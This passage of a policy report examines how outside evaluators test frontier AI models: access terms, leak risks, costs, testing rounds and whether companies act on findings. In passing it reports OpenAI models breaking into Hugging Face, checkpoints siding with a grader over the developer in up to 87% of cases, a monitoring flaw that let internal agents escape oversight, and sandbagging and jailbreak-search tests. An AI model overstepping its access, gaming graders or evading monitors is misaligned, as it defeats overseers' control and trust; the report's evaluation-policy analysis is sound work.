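| Research credits | The researcher | The developer | Yes | Same as any customer | Until the credits run out | The developer, often up to $1,000, then the researcher | The researcher |
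| METR inside Anthropic | METR | Anthropic could, on its own equipment | Yes | Internal tools and systems | Six people, no end date | METR's donors, with free tokens | METR, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Apollo | OpenAI could, on its own systems | Yes, within the material OpenAI selects | Selected checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Six people for four months | OpenAI supplies computing power; fees not stated | Apollo, but OpenAI can remove confidential material |

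No arrangement is best on every measure. A researcher with a credit grant can publish what she likes but has the least access, and the enclave protected AVERI's questions but gave AVERI no access to the model's internals. But deeper access does not always mean less freedom to publish. METR has better publication terms inside Anthropic than it had after reading OpenAI's documents on gpt-oss.

### Control over leaks and control over findings

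Developers supervise outside testers to stop them from stealing a model, misusing it or accidentally leaking its secrets, but supervision can also change what the testers find. One way to tell these effects apart is to ask whether a control would work the same way whatever the test showed, as a password that expires on an agreed date would. If the developer can see the first results before deciding whether to give the tester another week, it has some control over the findings, even if it cites security as the reason.

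Hurel and colleagues concentrate on security. Their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), based on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, covers seven risks. Someone could steal the model, either by taking its weights or by training a copy on its answers. They could also tamper with the model, get past its safeguards, or learn enough about the developer's methods to build something similar. Sensitive material could leak by accident, an attacker could steal a tester's login, and access could stay open after the test ends. Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of these risks.

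They then rate each risk for eight types of access. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. These are the high ratings for five of the eight types:

| Type of access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Getting past safeguards |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft, accidental exposure |
| Changing the model's internals | Tampering, getting past safeguards, weaponisation, access that stays open |
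| Training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods, accidental exposure |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |

The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their real examples did not involve evaluators. The closest is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, appeared on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a good argument against giving testers copies of the weights, but a much weaker one against API access or on-site work, because neither requires the tester to take a copy away.

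Hurel and colleagues classify their remedies as technical, procedural or contractual. Evaluators will also want to know which remedies let them adapt a test while it is running.

| Remedy | What it protects against | Effect on a tester who wants to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor login, hardware keys, expiring credentials | Stolen logins, access that stays open | None, if the expiry date allows time for retests |
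| Vetting, security training, duties to report breaches | Several risks | May delay the start, but not the work itself |
| Sandboxed fine-tuning | Getting past safeguards | Free to adapt inside the sandbox |
| An environment that allows no exports | Theft | Free to adapt, but can take out less evidence |
| Logging and review of sessions | Theft | Free to adapt, but the developer may see her questions |
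| Secure enclave | Theft, accidental exposure | Needs approval for new code |
| Time-limited access for attacks on safeguards | Getting past safeguards | Fewer rounds |
| An endpoint limited to one defined task, or need-to-know approval | Reconstruction of methods | Needs permission for any question she did not plan |

The remedies in the last row harm open-ended investigations the most. During METR's pilot at Anthropic, the tester found that changing a single setting caused the monitoring system to misclassify traffic from internal agents, making it much less likely to monitor them. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester limited to one predefined task would probably have missed it.

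Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers review patterns of queries and prohibit "distillation-style" data logging. These measures need careful wording, because a tester who searches automatically for jailbreaks also sends thousands of similar prompts and has to keep the answers to analyse them. A contract could let her store transcripts but forbid her to train a model on them. The developer could also phone her about a suspicious pattern before cutting off access.

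The framework's matrix rates tampering as a high risk when testers can change the model, but its table of remedies has no row for tampering. The developer could let testers change a separate copy and delete it afterwards. Testers could then fine-tune the copy as often as they liked without affecting the model that customers use.

Physical security can also make deeper access safer. In American patent cases, experts examine an opponent's source code on secured computers and cannot remove copies. According to MINT Research, Apollo Research has proposed a similar arrangement for models still in training. Apollo's evaluators would work on developer-controlled machines that limit how fast data can leave. They could read large numbers of raw chains of thought and follow up on odd ones, but could not easily remove the whole collection.

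Security measures like these do not address the developer's influence over findings. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and lower-level audits rely heavily on information from the company. A fourth-level audit could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

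A developer can also influence a report without editing it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, cannot stop the prospect of future access from shaping a current evaluation. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who receives a generous job offer from the company during the test and writes a favourable report because he fears losing both the job and the next invitation if he is critical. Bak-Coleman adds that the standard's check on employment does not cover pending offers.

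The story is invented and does not show that any real evaluator has done this. But METR has acknowledged that its relationships with companies affected some of its decisions, so the pressure exists. Waiting periods could deal with the job offer. Charnock and colleagues note that American law bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year, from paid work with a bank they supervised. The fear of losing the next invitation is harder to remove while the developer chooses its own evaluators.

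### What the tests cost

The main costs of an evaluation are running the model, the evaluators' time and the developer's staff time. Public figures for these cases cover the developer's staff time less well than the other two.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. Those evaluations were cheap compared with agent tests, in which a single long run can cost more than a thousand short questions. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that benchmarks that accurately measure models' hacking skills are becoming too expensive to build, because bigger tests use more and more computing power.

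Reading the results can cost more than producing them. The $400,000 in API credits that METR and Redwood used at OpenAI comes to about $300 per transcript, if none of it was spent on the agents' other messages and files. Other studies should cost less per transcript, because these transcripts were exceptionally long, but an evaluator who budgets only for running the agents could still run out of money before understanding what they did.

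The published staffing figures are easier to compare as person-weeks of 40 hours or five days:

| Work | People and time | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's attack on GPT-5's safeguards | 80 hours | 2 |
| METR's pilot on Anthropic's monitoring | One person for three weeks | 3 |
| METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI | Three people for six days on site | 3.6 |
| The UK institute's sandbagging game | 240 hours for the auditors | 6 |
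| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed | About 2.5 people for eleven weeks | 27.5 |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | Six people for four months | About 100, if all work full time |

If a person-week costs $5,000 in salary and overheads, staff costs were about $15,000 for METR's pilot and $140,000 for its assessment of research speed, and will be about $500,000 for Apollo's work. The on-site part of the OpenAI investigation would come to $18,000, a small fraction of its computing bill, although the investigators must have spent more time on analysis and writing elsewhere. Salaries may therefore matter more in a long investigation than in a short one, where computing power can be the main expense.

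The developer's staff time is harder to estimate. Charnock and colleagues list tasks such as vetting evaluators, setting up company devices and escorting visitors, but do not estimate the hours. They note that much of this work resembles onboarding a new employee, and expect the burden to fall more heavily on evaluators because so few organisations are qualified. Only a few details are public. OpenAI gave the gpt-oss reviewers a one-hour question session, and Anthropic employees gave METR about 15 interviews. Even if each interview took two hours including preparation, the total would have been less than one employee's working week. Collecting data and checking a report for secrets probably took longer.

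The type of arrangement also affects how staff time grows with the amount of testing. Suppose an engineer needs half a day to run each batch of a tester's prompts, or ten days to set up a secure interface that the tester can use herself. Developer-run testing takes less of the engineer's time up to 20 batches, and the interface takes less after that. If the developer runs the tests, ten batches take five days of the engineer's time and 200 take 100 days.

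Delaying a release could cost a developer more than any of this. Apollo argues that assessments of a training run can avoid that cost because they happen alongside training. Missing a problem can also be expensive. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Charnock and colleagues.

Evaluators have tried to avoid depending on developers' money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies or donations from their employees, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. AVERI also refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives. Both organisations use free API credits, which create less of a conflict of interest than a fee because they can't pay salaries. But an analysis that needs $400,000 of computing power may be impossible without the credits, and a developer can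 decline to provide them next time.

MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested that the industry could pool its funding, or that companies could "pay but not select" their auditors. The second idea would also address Bak-Coleman's concern about future access. If an independent body assigned evaluators, they would not lose the next invitation by writing a critical report. A law would probably be needed to make developers accept the evaluators assigned to them.

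### Ten rounds or two hundred

A tester has 20 business days, the period in the EU's code. If the developer runs her prompts and returns the results after two days, she gets ten rounds. If she can query the model herself and revises her test ten times a day, she gets 200. In general:

Rounds = T / (r + d)

T is the length of the testing period, r is the time the tester needs to run a test, read the results and revise the test, and d is the delay the developer adds. With live access, r is 0.1 days and d is zero, while developer-run batches leave r unchanged but raise d to 1.9 days.

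Extra rounds don't help an evaluator measure how often a known failure occurs. If the model passes all 10,000 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.03%, whether she sends them in one batch or 200. OpenAI used its fixed sets of questions this way for gpt-oss, after training the versions it wanted to test.

Revising a test can invalidate a comparison. Apollo fine-tuned checkpoints from an OpenAI training run and tested whether they put a grader's preferences above the developer's. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader 87% of the time and an earlier one 40%, according to MINT Research. Those figures are comparable because both checkpoints faced the same scenario.

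Extra rounds help when each result suggests the next test. Suppose a tester has to find a series of clues and can't look for one until she has found the one before. Each variation she tries has a 10% chance of revealing the next clue. With live access, she tries one variation per round. With developer-run batches, she sends 50 variations per round, which gives her a 99.5% chance of finding the next clue each time.

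| Task | Ten developer-run rounds | 200 live rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Measure a known failure with 10,000 prompts | Same precision | Same precision |
| Follow a trail of 5 clues | Almost certain to succeed, in about 10 days | Almost certain to succeed, in about 5 days |
| Follow a trail of 15 clues | Impossible | About a 90% chance of success |

The developer-run batches contain 500 variations in total, against 200 for the live tester, but the extra variations do not help with the longer trail. Larger batches make up for bad guesses within a round, but they can't reveal a clue that depends on a result the tester has not yet seen.

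A faster turnaround would solve much of this problem. If the developer returned results within half a day, the tester would get 40 rounds and could probably follow all 15 clues in about eight days. A contract could guarantee this without giving her direct access to the model. But the faster turnaround would take more of the engineer's time, and the developer would still see her questions and results first.

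Some tests with many steps need few human rounds, because an automated tester can carry on a long conversation within a single run. The human tester needs another round only to change the automated tester's instructions or the test itself.

Long agent tasks also reduce the advantage of live access. If each run takes a day, r rises to about 1.1 days. The live tester then gets 18 rounds and the developer-run test gets six, so the advantage falls from twentyfold to threefold. She can run several versions at once, but she still has to wait for the results.

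Rate limits can have a similar effect. Axios reports that researchers often share a single API endpoint with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap. If a tester's share is 40 runs a day and she needs 20 repetitions to see whether a change made a difference, she gets two rounds a day, or 40 in the whole period, which is no better than with the half-day turnaround. Raising the cap would help her more than access to the model's activations, at least for this kind of search.

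More rounds also produce more false alarms. If each revision has a 5% chance of giving a striking result by luck, 200 revisions will give about ten, while ten revisions will usually give none or one. The tester should therefore use new prompts, chosen in advance, to check anything she finds. The developer or an enclave could run that final check, because by then she knows what to ask.

### What companies do with the findings

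Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to ensure outside evaluators' results are useful, now that major companies have promised access to their operations. The distinction between access and evidence matters most when an evaluator finds nothing wrong.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. An evaluator with broad access looks for it with methods that would catch such a fault 10% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to about 18%. With methods that would catch it 80% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%, which is much more reassuring, but a press release could describe both evaluations as six weeks of work inside the company.

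Evaluators rarely know how often their methods would catch a real fault. They can estimate this roughly by testing the methods on models with planted faults, as in the auditing games. A developer could also hide such a model among the checkpoints it gives to an embedded team. If the team missed the fault, readers would have reason to be cautious when it reported finding none in the other checkpoints. Either test is only a rough guide, because a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

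When evaluators do find something, the company still has to act on it. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies had done so. Its four authors collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings and narrowed them down:

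| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, findings without a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 (86%) |

To count as a response, a measure had to be specific, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%, met this standard.

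Companies may have acted on some of the other 86% by fixing a problem quietly, or by announcing a new safeguard without crediting the outsiders who showed that it was necessary. If they had silently fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57%. The study also relied on published reports, so it would miss a flaw that testers reported in private and the developer fixed before release. However, a documented fix may not work. The figures are best read as a measure of what the public can verify, and companies have done badly on that measure.

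The overall figures can't show whether deeper access leads to more action, because they pool tests that used many kinds of access. A company may take a finding more seriously when its own staff worked with the evaluator, but it may also have more power to keep that finding confidential. A useful follow-up would compare how often companies respond to findings from public APIs, pre-release tests and on-site work, although confidential findings would still be hard to count.

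Governments responded publicly somewhat more often, though this was measured differently. The Belfer Center found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some documented effect on policy, but only one case involved binding action. It compared AI evaluators' position with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently.

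Developers could start by publishing a list of their responses to an evaluator's recommendations, which would take fairly little work. OpenAI did this in its account of the gpt-oss review, listing which recommendations it had adopted and which it had declined. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish their planned responses after every embedded assessment and report on their progress. The evaluator should then retest the important fixes, since the list shows only what the developer says it has done.

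A new Illinois law could eventually add some legal pressure. According to MINT Research, it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo compliance audits starting in January 2028 and to publish summaries. Those audits could cover outside evaluators' findings if developers promised in their safety frameworks to respond in writing to each serious finding.
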